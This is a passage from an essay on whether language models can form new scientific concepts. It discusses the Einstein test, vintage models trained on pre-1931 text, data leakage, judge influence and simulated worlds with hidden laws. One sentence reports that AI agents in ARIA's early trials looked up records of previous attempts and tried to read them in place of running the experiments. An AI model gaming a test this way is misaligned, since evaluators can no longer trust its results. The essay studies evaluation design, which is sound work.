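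Bayesian inference doesn't lead to that conclusion by itself. Suppose a new theory starts with odds of one to a billion, and nine independent observations are each ten times as likely under the new theory as under the old one. After all nine, the odds are even. Only a theory that starts with zero probability can never become likely, and a language model gives every text some positive probability.

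Casado's point is more convincing for a model trained to predict what physicists will write than for one trained to predict measurements. In 1900, the best prediction of the next paper on Mercury's orbit would not have involved curved spacetime, however strong the evidence was. Training a model to predict measurements would instead reward it for matching the observed orbit.

The proposed date is a bigger problem. Einstein rejected absolute time in 1905, and Hermann Minkowski combined space and time into spacetime in 1908. Training data up to 1915 would include both ideas. In the interview, Misra gives the date as 1916 or 1911, and both have the same problem. Misra also lists black holes and gravitational lensing among the clues that Newton's physics was incomplete, but astronomers observed neither until after Einstein had published general relativity, his theory of gravity. A fair test would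 need a cut-off before 1905 for special relativity and before 1907, when Einstein began to publish on it, for general relativity.

### What unlimited computing power would do

"Never" is the wrong word if the model is allowed to use its computing power to search, since a list of every possible text would include Einstein's papers. Misra could reply that producing such a list isn't discovery, because the list doesn't identify the right theory. But a program could also use computing power to choose among theories. It could work out what each one predicts, compare the predictions with known measurements, and rank the theories by how short they are and how well they fit.

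General relativity might not come first in that ranking. Mercury's orbit rotates by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894, the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested fixing this by changing the exponent in Newton's inverse-square law from 2 to 2.00000016. His change adds eight digits to Newton's law, while general relativity requires a lot of geometry. Other facts, including the motion of the Moon and the constant speed of light, count against Hall's law, but they might still leave several candidates. A physicist would then find where the candidates' predictions differ and make a new measurement there, as Arthur Eddington did in 1919 with starlight passing close to the Sun.

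So a model with unlimited computing power would produce a list that includes relativity, and the list would probably be fairly short. It could still be true that no *realistic* amount would be enough, but anyone who claims this needs to say how much computing power they mean.

### The jump from experience to axioms

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a more careful argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter, which shows a jump from sense experience to axioms, followed by a logical path from the axioms to testable consequences. Zahavy then sorts reasoning into the three kinds that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described. Peirce illustrated them with a sack of beans.

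| Inference | What you know | What you infer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every bean in the sack is white, and these beans are from the sack | These beans are white |
| Induction | These beans are from the sack, and they are white | Every bean in the sack is white |
| Abduction | Every bean in the sack is white, and these beans are white | These beans are from the sack |

According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can perform abduction when it means choosing the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does in making a diagnosis. But he argues that they can't invent an explanation for which language has no template yet.

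Zahavy argues that Einstein must have done this because neither of the other two kinds of inference could have produced general relativity. Induction needs data that the old theory gets wrong, and Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Astronomers blamed its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Deduction starts from axioms, so it can't supply them. Einstein found the crucial axiom by imagining physical sensations. A person falling from a roof feels no gravity, and a physicist in a box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, an idea now called the equivalence principle. Language models have no sensations to imagine, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of such a jump and recommends simulated worlds in which an AI system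 can act.

Zahavy and Misra reach the same conclusion from opposite accounts of the evidence against Newton. Misra says there were many clues and a model would explain them away, while Zahavy says there were hardly any, so a model would have nothing to learn from. They also disagree about whether a model would pass the test. Zahavy thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had by 1915. Many of those were in print by 1913, so on Zahavy's account a model with Misra's cut-off might well succeed.

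In Zahavy's history, conflicts between existing theories also signalled a problem, apart from any wrong predictions. The constant speed of light in Maxwell's theory contradicted absolute time, and Newton's gravity acted at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy concedes that an AI system could plausibly find the first contradiction in the literature, and even classes proposing a field theory of gravity modelled on Maxwell's as deduction. This makes the remaining jump much smaller. It still requires the equivalence principle, but "acceleration", "gravity" and "observer" were all familiar words. Physicists had also already measured that all bodies fall alike to within one part in a billion, and Einstein treated this coincidence as an identity.

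Whether that step takes a body is the subject of a reply by Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*. People with bodies created science's diagrams and equations, Farmer argues, but you don't need a body to use them. A good representation can make a hidden relationship visible without any new physical experience. Farmer concentrates on "identity abduction", the proposal that two separately developed structures are really the same thing, and sets four conditions for it:

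- nobody supplied the correspondence in the prompt or its context;
- the proposal says exactly which object corresponds to which;
- it has at least one consequence that others can check;
- the check comes after the proposal.

Farmer's example is a model that received a figure about the lasting effects of gravitational waves. The model proposed, and then verified, that the central mathematical structure was equivalent to one that cosmologists use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. One case can refute the claim that no model can do this, as Farmer says, but it can't show how often models do it. The case also answers only the part of Zahavy's argument about bodies. An identity abduction joins two existing structures, so a defender of closure can still call it recombination.

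### Where Einstein and Planck got their parts

By that standard, though, much of general relativity is recombination too. Bernhard Riemann had founded the geometry of curved spaces in 1854, and Einstein's friend Marcel Grossmann recognised that Riemann's measure of curvature was what Einstein needed. By 1913 the two had almost reached the final equations, but they gave up on that approach because they wrongly believed it didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two more years to find the final equations.

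In special relativity, if two nearby events differ by x, y and z in position and by t in time, their separation s is given by s² = x² + y² + z² − c²t², where c is the speed of light. The coefficients 1, 1, 1 and −c² are the same everywhere. The central mathematical change in general relativity is to add six coefficients for mixed terms such as xy and let all ten vary from place to place. Gravity is an effect of that variation. Riemann had already made the same change to the ordinary formula for distance.

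Ord also replaces a constant with a varying term to extend a curve into a ripple covering the whole plane. This kind of extension is called hyperpolation. Ord's other example is a lamp near a wall. The edge of the bright patch on the wall is a hyperbola, √(x² + 1). Replacing the 1 with y² gives √(x² + y²), a cone, which is the shape of the whole beam. Ord compares this to abduction, since the cone is simpler than its slice and explains it. The method seems to work best when the whole is simpler than the part, and even then it may not give a unique answer. For example, the ripple's centre could lie on either side of the line of measurements.

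In 2024, Ord suggested that AI systems lacked deep creativity because they were bad at hyperpolation, or generalising into a new dimension. Part of the evidence was that language models seemed to have produced no new results in mathematics or science, but they have since produced some. Ord also noted that systems that turn a photograph into a video are an exception. A photograph contains no variation in time, but these systems have learned from many films how scenes continue. So a model can learn to hyperpolate from demonstrations. Mathematical writing is full of such demonstrations, including the steps from real to complex numbers and from flat to curved space. However, they don't show a physicist which of the many constants in a theory to allow to vary, and that choice may be most of the difficulty.

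Riemann's concept also made the final equation far easier to find. In Einstein's notation it reads Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ, which has 15 symbols. With three plausible options for each symbol, there are about 14 million candidates, few enough for a computer to check. But Rᵢₖ, which describes curvature, abbreviates a very long expression in the ten coefficients and their rates of change. Without the abbreviation, the equations run to thousands of symbols, and even 1,000 symbols with three options each give about 10^477 candidates. The long version expresses the same thing as the short one, so by a strict definition of closure the concept of curvature adds nothing, but it shortens a search that would never finish to one that could take an afternoon.

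*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) offers Max Planck as a second case. Classical physics implied that a hot object should radiate an infinite amount of energy. The paper argues that a theory can absorb small discrepancies, but that a contradiction this large requires a new axiom, one that neither the data nor the existing rules could supply. Planck proposed that energy comes in units of a fixed size for each frequency.

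That solution also drew on earlier work. In 1877, Ludwig Boltzmann divided energy into equal units so that he could count arrangements, and planned to shrink the units to zero at the end. Planck, who already had a formula that fitted new measurements, used Boltzmann's method but left out the last step, keeping the units at a finite size. Physicists, including Planck, took years to accept what this change meant.

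None of this makes relativity or quantum theory less original. Ord remarks that you could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory isn't in the Bible. An idea can be new even when every part of it is old, so building with parts learned from human data doesn't settle whether a model can form a new concept.

### Giving up the obvious answer

Misra and Zahavy both expect a model to keep patching the old theory because the old theory comes naturally. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested a small version of this in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. In each problem, the model receives a description of part of a mathematical structure and must fill in the rest. Added constraints rule out the natural default answer and leave exactly one correct answer, apart from the choice of names.

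In the simplest problem, a hidden set contains one element that the data refer to and, by default, nothing else. The constraints require an operation on the set that moves at least one element, restores the original arrangement when applied twice, and leaves the known element in place. One or two elements are too few, because the known element can't move and a single new element would have nowhere to go. With three elements, the operation can swap the two new ones. The constraints allow no more than three, so the model has to invent exactly two elements that the data never refer to.

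Without the constraints, three of the fourteen models gave the default answer in 106 of 108 cases. With the constraints, the same three gave the correct answer in 159 of 162. Across all models and runs, models gave the excluded default once in 13,300 answers. This counts against the idea that a model always gives the most familiar answer. Familiar meanings did lead models into errors in the programs with swapped symbols, but those programs could take hundreds of steps.

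Shi and colleagues point out that they supplied the constraints and the form of the answer. Einstein had to decide for himself that the constant speed of light was a requirement and absolute time was only a default assumption. Their experiment did not test whether a model can make that kind of decision, which is the one that matters most to Zahavy.

### A textbook on an unknown subject

A model that forms a concept must also be able to build on it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that a model with fixed weights can't do this to any depth. He was describing learning in which each new understanding makes the next one possible, as happens when AlphaZero plays millions of games or a person spends 20 years in a career. AlphaZero's weights change as it learns, and so do the connections in a person's brain. A language model in use normally keeps the same weights and can only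 add text to its context window, the text it can process at once.

Byrnes proposes a thought experiment. Train a model on text from which someone has removed linear algebra and everything that depends on it. Then put textbooks on linear algebra into its context window, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, for these reasons:

1. The subject is a tower of concepts. You can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices.
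2. During one pass through the network, information travels only from earlier layers to later ones. If each new concept takes several layers to work out, the network runs out of layers before it reaches the higher concepts.
3. After each pass, the model adds one token and starts again from the first layer with the same weights, so the textbook is as unfamiliar as it was before.
4. The model's own notes don't help, because they are just more text in the window, and the textbook already explains matrices about as well as text can.

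A critic replied that a chain of thought removes the limit in the second step, because conclusions that the last layer puts into words reach the first layer on the next pass. The model could write explanations that suit its early layers, try several, and learn through RL which kinds work. The model also stores intermediate results for the text it has read, which might partly substitute for changed weights.

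The stored results are of limited help because each layer can read only those stored at its own depth. Results from the deepest layers can reach the early layers only if the model writes them out as text. Each token of text also carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. But a model can write many tokens, and the critic's point about words holds.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points in the same direction and is three times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix. A model that had never seen the term could check this by following the definition and writing down each multiplication and addition. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle carry out any computation this way, but doesn't count that as understanding.

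Spelling out a concept in full quickly becomes impractical. If every definition uses three concepts from the level below, a concept ten levels up takes 3¹⁰, or 59,049, pieces. Mathematicians avoid this by treating a concept as a unit. Once they know that certain matrices have perpendicular eigenvectors, they use that fact without going back to the arithmetic. A model can also quote its earlier results, but it has to identify when one of them applies, and people mostly learn to do that through practice. The disagreement is therefore about whether reading and writing can replace practice, which the number of layers doesn't determine.

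Nobody had run the linear-algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. Models can learn shallow things from the context window. On The a16z Show, Misra recalls inventing a language for querying cricket statistics, which GPT-3 could use after seeing a few examples in the prompt. The long proofs of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's argument, because agents worked for days with their own intermediate results and passed insights to one another in writing. If their weights stayed fixed, notes can convey much more than his argument suggests. However, those agents had already learned the surrounding mathematics in training, and Byrnes's thought experiment excludes that knowledge.

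Even if Byrnes is right, the limit applies only to a model whose weights are fixed. Developers can train a new model on the previous model's output, and Byrnes leaves open the possibility that a system that updates its weights could keep learning.

### What counts as a new concept?

People pick their examples of conceptual leaps after finding out which ones succeeded. The planet Vulcan, proposed to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, also went beyond the data, but it does not exist. To test models fairly, researchers need a criterion they can apply before they know whether a concept will succeed. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* calls testing for transformational creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem.

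One precise way to define forming a new concept comes from logic and is called predicate invention. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines it as creating concepts or relations that aren't in the initial language of a learning problem. Suppose that language can express only that one person is a parent of another. "Grandparent" is then just an abbreviation, because you can always replace it with "parent of a parent". But a learner that introduces "ancestor" adds something the language lacked. The term covers parents, grandparents, great-grandparents and so on without end, and no single formula of ordinary first-order logic can express that using "parent" alone.

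Researchers can apply this test without hindsight, but the result depends on the language they start with. For example, a programming language that lets definitions refer to themselves can define "ancestor" in two lines. A model trained on most of what people have written starts with a language that can express almost everything, so by this test both models and people would rarely invent concepts. Whether a new concept is true is a separate question, because a proof checker can show that it is consistent with given premises but not that it matches anything in nature.

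Cao and Yang object to calling everything composition, because composition requires units that already exist. Their own test is whether a concept shortens enough solutions to justify adding it. This seems more useful for models, because a concept can pass even if it could already be expressed in existing terms. Researchers could also set up the test before a model proposes a concept. They would fix a set of unsolved problems and a search budget, let the model propose a concept, and give that concept to a second solver that has never seen the model's reasoning. If the second solver then finds solutions that it couldn't find before within the same budget, the concept has helped it solve the problems.

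To count as new, the concept would also have to be absent from the training data, even under another name, which is hard to establish for a model trained on so much text. The result would also depend on which problems were used to test the concept. Riemann introduced his concept of curvature in 1854, but Einstein and Grossmann did not use it in physics until almost 60 years later, so a test made up of the physics problems of 1854 would have rejected it.

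## Can a model rediscover knowledge withheld from its training?

Researchers can pick a discovery that people have already made, train a model on text that doesn't contain it, and see whether the model rediscovers it. Deliberately leaving the discovery out is the surest way to know that it is missing from the training data. Researchers also know that the problem can be solved, because at least one person has solved it, whereas an open problem may have no solution within reach.

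### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that he would train an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If the system succeeded, he would call it artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of humans. According to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026), he doesn't think current systems generate hypotheses this good.

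As with Misra's prediction, the cutoff date makes the test easier than it sounds. The equivalence principle was in print by 1911, so the model could read the idea Zahavy says language models can't reach. It would still have to find the field equations, but that task is closer to the long technical work AI systems did in the 2026 proofs. A system could therefore pass Hassabis's test without refuting Zahavy's claim.

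In May 2026, five researchers published a more detailed protocol, also called the Einstein Test. Developers first submit their system's design and training procedure. A committee of experts then chooses a historical breakthrough and compiles what people knew before it. The system can train on this material and reread it during the test. It receives the problem that scientists of the time faced. It can also request experiments, and experts supply the results of any that were feasible then. To pass, the system must produce a solution that is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

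Allowing experiments is an improvement, because a system can't choose between two theories by reading alone if both fit everything on record. But it is hard to state the problem without giving away the answer. For special relativity, the protocol's suggested task is to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation is a prediction of Einstein's theory that nobody had observed in 1905, so the question would already contain much of the answer.

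### A programmer from 1930

The models closest to these proposals are vintage models, which developers train only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The modern model does better on standard tests, but removing the questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves its lead.

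Levine and colleagues tested whether such models could learn to program in Python, a language that appeared about 60 years after Talkie's cutoff. In each prompt, they gave the model a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and asked it to write a new one. Each model had 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models did far worse than modern models of the same design, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to the examples.

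In the most interesting case, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message with a five-place shift cipher and asked for the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But Talkie had 100 attempts, and a model that made this change by chance 3 percent of the time would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The number of successes would be more informative than whether there was at least one.

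If Talkie did understand what it was doing, this is a small example of what critics of the closure claim have in mind. People had used shift ciphers for centuries before 1930, and anyone who knows how they work knows to decode a message by shifting the letters back. Talkie would have carried out a method from its training text in a notation it had never seen.

### Asking the nineteenth century for quantum theory

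Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something much closer to the Einstein test with Machina Mirabilis, a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1900. Hla wanted it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a physicist in an accelerating box.

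On the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the suggestion, and most of its other answers failed. It could produce plausible physics prose, but mostly by imitating the way old texts were written. The suggestion about pulses may have been imitation too. The physicist George Stokes proposed in the late 1890s that X-rays were irregular pulses in the ether, so the phrase could have appeared in the model's training data if it covered that period's physics. Einstein's idea was useful because it tied the energy of each quantum to the light's frequency, which Stokes's proposal did not do.

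These failures provide very little evidence about closure, because the models are so weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) compared several vintage models, including Hla's, on multiple-choice questions from school science. The table gives the percentage of questions each base model answered correctly. Guessing would get about 25 percent.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
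|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis (GPT-1900) | 1900 | 3.3 | 37 | 24 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43 | 28 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56 | 36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 51 | 28 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77 | 52 |

Hla's base model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Modern wording explains some of its low score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a different test, about everyday activities, in the prose of around 1800, Hla's score rose from 32 to 36 percent, while Qwen's fell from 66 to 54. Even so, Hla is too weak at basic science for a failure to rediscover relativity to tell us much about whether models can make discoveries.

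Larger vintage models may be slow to arrive. TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues released in June 2026, is smaller than Talkie and was trained on only 54 billion tokens. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described Talkie as one of the largest models of this kind. Levine's team estimates it could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems behind the proofs of 2026, and the amount of text from 1911 is fixed.

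The poor quality of the old text is a further handicap. Most of it comes from scanned pages that software has converted to text, often with many errors. In Levine's experiments, training on this raw output was only 30 percent as efficient as training on versions typed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent.

Both Talkie and TypewriterLM also learned almost entirely from English text, but Riemann, Minkowski and Einstein published mainly in German. Only 0.13 percent of TypewriterLM's training text comes from Royal Society scientific papers, although its books also include some science. A model like this therefore lacks much of what Einstein had read, as well as what he discovered.

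### How the future gets into old text

Small size and missing sources make a vintage model more likely to fail, but other problems make it more likely to succeed for the wrong reason. The most obvious is leakage, when text from after the cutoff gets into the training data. An old book may have a modern introduction, or a catalogue may give the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records of this kind. For journals and other series, the date in the record can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for one from before 1913. Better software for reading scans doesn't solve the problem, because modern AI systems sometimes insert modern facts into the old text they transcribe, as Levine's team found.

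Talkie's developers trained a filter to remove documents containing anachronisms, but the model can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Even a tiny fraction of later text can spoil a test. If one token in a million came from after the cutoff, Talkie would have been trained on about 260,000 such tokens, enough for two or three popular books on relativity.

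Leaks are also hard to measure. Luo and colleagues asked the vintage models about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate information that wasn't in the question. The best-performing version of TypewriterLM answered correctly for 0.1 percent of the events after its cutoff and 6.2 percent of those before it. Talkie answered correctly for none of the events after its cutoff and 34.5 percent of those before it. The low scores after the cutoff are weak evidence against leaks, because a model that can't recall most of the events its training text was supposed to cover would probably also fail to recall something it had read once by accident. Developers could measure the test's sensitivity by adding a few passages about an invented event to the training data and then asking about it.

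A leak of withheld knowledge into the training data matters mainly when a model succeeds. If a model fails to rediscover relativity even though its training data included a stray page about it, the failure is, if anything, more striking.

### Help from a modern teacher

Developers have to train a vintage base model further before it can answer questions well, and this usually involves a modern model. Levine and colleagues improved Talkie's answers by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them, and Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They then trained Talkie on conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this introduces modern influence, and an earlier version of Talkie wrote in bulleted lists after this kind of training. Luo and colleagues say that Hla's model learned to follow instructions from answers written by modern models.

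A judge can pass on knowledge without stating it. Each time it chooses the better of two answers, it supplies up to one bit of information. Picking Einstein's equation out of the 14 million short candidates considered earlier takes about 24 bits, so a few dozen well-chosen comparisons could in principle be enough. Most comparisons in ordinary training are about style or helpfulness, and Talkie's judge wasn't meant to teach it physics. But a judge with knowledge of relativity would tend to reward physics answers that are closer to it.

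TypewriterLM's developers greatly reduced this risk by taking its example answers from old documents. A program rejected any answer containing words that weren't in the source document, apart from a short list of common words such as "the". Modern models still wrote some of the questions and helped select the answers. Levine's team hopes eventually to use vintage models as judges, which would remove the modern model from training, but its replacement would be much weaker.

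The people who write the prompts also know the answer. Hla's prompts pointed the model to the photoelectric effect and the accelerating box, out of everything physicists of the time might have thought about. If there were 1,000 puzzles and observations to choose from, there would be about 166 million ways to pick three, so the right choice would carry about 27 bits of information. Einstein had to make that choice himself, though not from a list, and he had colleagues to talk to.

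Hindsight can also affect the result after the model has answered. A researcher who reads thousands of answers and notices the one about independent pulses is doing the evaluation that Sutton says generative models can't do. To get credit for a discovery, the model should have to choose its own best answer before anyone who knows the modern theory sees the others. It should also get a reasonable number of attempts, because thousands of physicists worked for years on the problems of 1905 and nearly all of them would have failed the Einstein test.

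### Disguising a known discovery

Current models are strong enough for a serious test, but their training data already contains the answers. *Time Machine Experiments* points out that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned later. Another approach is to disguise the problem so that the model doesn't recognise it.

Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, tested whether ChatGPT Pro could rediscover Johannes Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses. Kepler worked from Tycho Brahe's observations of where Mars and the Sun appeared in the sky. Because these were made from a moving Earth, he had to separate the Earth's motion from that of Mars. Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a sun, a planet similar to Mars and a star similar to Polaris, altering the orbits slightly so that the model couldn't recognise the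 real ones. The data were about ten times as precise as Brahe's. Panchekha told the model that they came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" and followed an extremely simple, almost geometrical rule.

The model worked for 67 minutes, found that the measurements repeated in cycles, and tried combining circular motions. At one point it tested the sum of two circles, which is what you would see from the Earth if both planets circled the Sun. It then got stuck adjusting details, and its final summary described a rotating ray and a "breathing" orbit. When Panchekha told it that the answer involved two ellipses seen through a spherical transformation, it worked for another 41 minutes and reported that this fitted better. Panchekha concludes that it had the insight of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre, but not that of Kepler.

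This was one run of one model, and Panchekha admits that the disguise may have made the task too hard. Kepler knew that his angles were positions in the sky, so he knew how to interpret them. ChatGPT had to discover that the angles were positions on a sphere, even though they were presented as coming from a circuit.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows more clearly how disguising a problem affects a model's performance. A model with 20 billion parameters saw pairs of competing explanations, such as relativistic mass and Lorentz's ether, and had to identify the one that reinterpreted existing concepts. Three of the cases were historical, and the researchers constructed the other two. The model was right 87 percent of the time when the quantities had their real names, but only 48 percent of the time, about the same as guessing, when the researchers replaced those names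 with arbitrary ones.

When the names were removed, the model's accuracy on the constructed cases fell from 83 to 25 percent, although it can't have read about those cases. The names evidently helped it in some way other than by identifying a famous episode, perhaps by showing which quantities were physical and how they were related. A disguise can therefore remove information that a scientist would legitimately use. The relativity result is still consistent with the model remembering the history, because the model got that case right every time even without the names, and the researchers say the formula is recognisable from the algebra alone. The experiment is mainly useful as a warning about test design, since there were only 60 trials per condition and choosing between two finished explanations is much easier than inventing one.

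### Research problems with the solutions removed

Developers can avoid disguises by testing a model on discoveries made after its training. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) had a model restate the abstracts of 1,214 papers from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, as problems without their solutions. Other models then proposed solutions without searching the internet, and revised them until two language models acting as critics accepted them. According to a model acting as judge, the best model produced a feasible and complete solution for more than 70 percent of the problems. The best model matched the published solution at most 19 percent of the time.

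Mishra and colleagues take the gap between these numbers as evidence of problem-solving instead of recall. The gap is weak evidence, because a proposal can differ from one paper's solution and still come from another paper. In one of their examples, the published paper used ideas from neuroscience-inspired computing, while both models suggested established statistical methods. Mishra and colleagues also caution that some of the 2025 papers may have been public before the models' training ended.

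The success rate also depends on the judge. Using a different model as judge raised the best model's success rate from 74 to 84 percent, but the rediscovery rate only changed from 19 to 18 percent. Verdicts seem to vary much less between judges on whether a proposal matches a known answer than on whether an unfamiliar proposal would work, which is a good reason to use withheld discoveries in tests.

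In a separate blind comparison using newer papers, 20 researchers judged whether the models' proposals or the published ones better solved the problem, and they chose the models' in 73.5 percent of decided cases. However, the researchers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and nobody had tested the models' proposals.

The models did worst when the published solution borrowed an idea from another field. One such solution made AI agents faster by copying a trick from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before knowing whether they will need them. Both models suggested more ordinary improvements, such as storing results for reuse, although they had surely read about processors. Mishra and colleagues conclude that training teaches models methods and the fields where people use them, but not how to carry methods between fields. If so, models would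 be limited even in recombining what humans have already shown them. But the models tested were open ones from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's October 2026 solutions apply at least one trick, Sauer's, in very different areas of mathematics.

### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

Researchers can also invent the knowledge they withhold. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ from the laws on Earth, according to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they can't enter any model's training data.

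In each world, ARIA's system, Albert, has three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours. After an initial exploration, one agent proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, another chooses which to pursue, and a third runs the experiment. They repeat this until the second agent decides the theory is complete or time runs out.

The strongest models ARIA tested were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

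ARIA's scoring is generous. It runs each model three times per world and counts only the best run, so a model that finds every rule in a third of its runs would get full marks about 70 percent of the time. It also doesn't subtract points for wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting many guesses. Contamination turned up even in ARIA's early trials, where agents looked for records of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing experiments, until ARIA blocked access.

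These results count against the idea that models can only state laws they have read. Whether they show more depends on the secret rules. If a rule says that two chemicals react only in the cold, a model can express it by combining familiar words, and finding it takes careful experiments but no new concept. ARIA could make the test more relevant by including a world whose rules are very long in ordinary terms but short when written with one new quantity, as the laws of gravity are when written with Riemann's curvature.

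According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), either artificial worlds or historical tests could show whether AI systems can invent simple theories. If systems did well on them but produced no comparable theory of the real world, part of the explanation might be that the undiscovered laws of physics are too complex or too hard to test.

### Matched models

Each of these tests withholds a discovery from the training data. Resolving the dispute about closure also requires withholding the methods of discovery, meaning mathematics, code and accounts of search. The obvious experiment is to train models that differ only in whether their data include this material.

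Researchers could start with two models, but eight would be better, one for each combination of including or leaving out the three kinds of text. They would replace whatever they removed with other text, so that every model read the same amount. Filtering would have to be extremely thorough. If mathematics made up 2 percent of a trillion tokens and the filter removed 99 percent of it, 200 million tokens would remain, roughly 2,000 books. Researchers could estimate the effect of the remaining text by training more models with known amounts of mathematics put back in. Byrnes's thought experiment about linear algebra has the same structure but removes only one subject.

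All the models would then get the same training, including RL on the same problems with the same verifier. A model that had never seen code might fail only because it couldn't write its answer in a form the verifier accepts. Researchers could avoid this by inventing a simple notation and teaching it to every model with the same few examples.

The test problems would come from newly invented formal systems, so that no model could have seen them, and a program would check the answers. Researchers would test the models before and after RL and count how many attempts each model needed. They would also include some easy problems, because they couldn't compare the models if every model failed the whole test.

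Part of this comparison already exists for Talkie and its web-trained twin, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers for controlled comparisons. In *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm trained Talkie on 100,000 records of an agent fixing software, then tested it on 446 real programming tasks. Talkie solved an average of 20 tasks, or 4.5 percent, over five runs that ranged from 16 to 23. Ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder* reports that the twin, after the same later training, solved an average of about 26, or 5.8 percent, over three runs of 23, 23 and 31. The runs varied enough that the difference could be due to chance.

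Once both models had learned from the same records, the twin therefore had little or no measurable advantage from having read modern text, including some code. This is surprising because the vintage models were far behind when they had only a few examples of Python in the prompt. The two tests are different, so the gap may have closed less than it seems. But the results suggest that later training can make up for much of what the original text lacks, at least for weak models on tasks they usually fail.

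Comparing Talkie with its twin doesn't settle the dispute about closure. Talkie's training text included plenty of mathematics and many accounts of discovery from before 1931, and the two models differ in their exposure to all later writing, not just code. The later training consisted of demonstrations of the same kind of work as the test. The study of small models with different shares of code controlled the training text much better, but it didn't give the models equal later training or test them on anything like a discovery.

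The full comparison could have several outcomes. In the table, the "full" model has read all three kinds of text, and the "stripped" model has read none of them.

| Result on the new problems | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The full model succeeds and the stripped model fails, even after long RL | Methods in human text extend what a model can reach, and reward doesn't easily replace them |
| The full model leads at first, but RL closes the gap | The text saves computation, but trial and error can supply the methods |
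| Both succeed before RL | Ordinary prose is enough for these problems, or the filter missed too much |
| Both fail, even after long RL | The models are too weak, or the methods in the text don't help them construct new solutions |

Only tests on larger models could distinguish between the two explanations in the last row. If the full model began to succeed with increasing size but the stripped one didn't, that would mean the earlier models failed because they were too weak. If neither improved on the new problems while both kept improving on easier ones, defenders of closure would have much better evidence than they have now.

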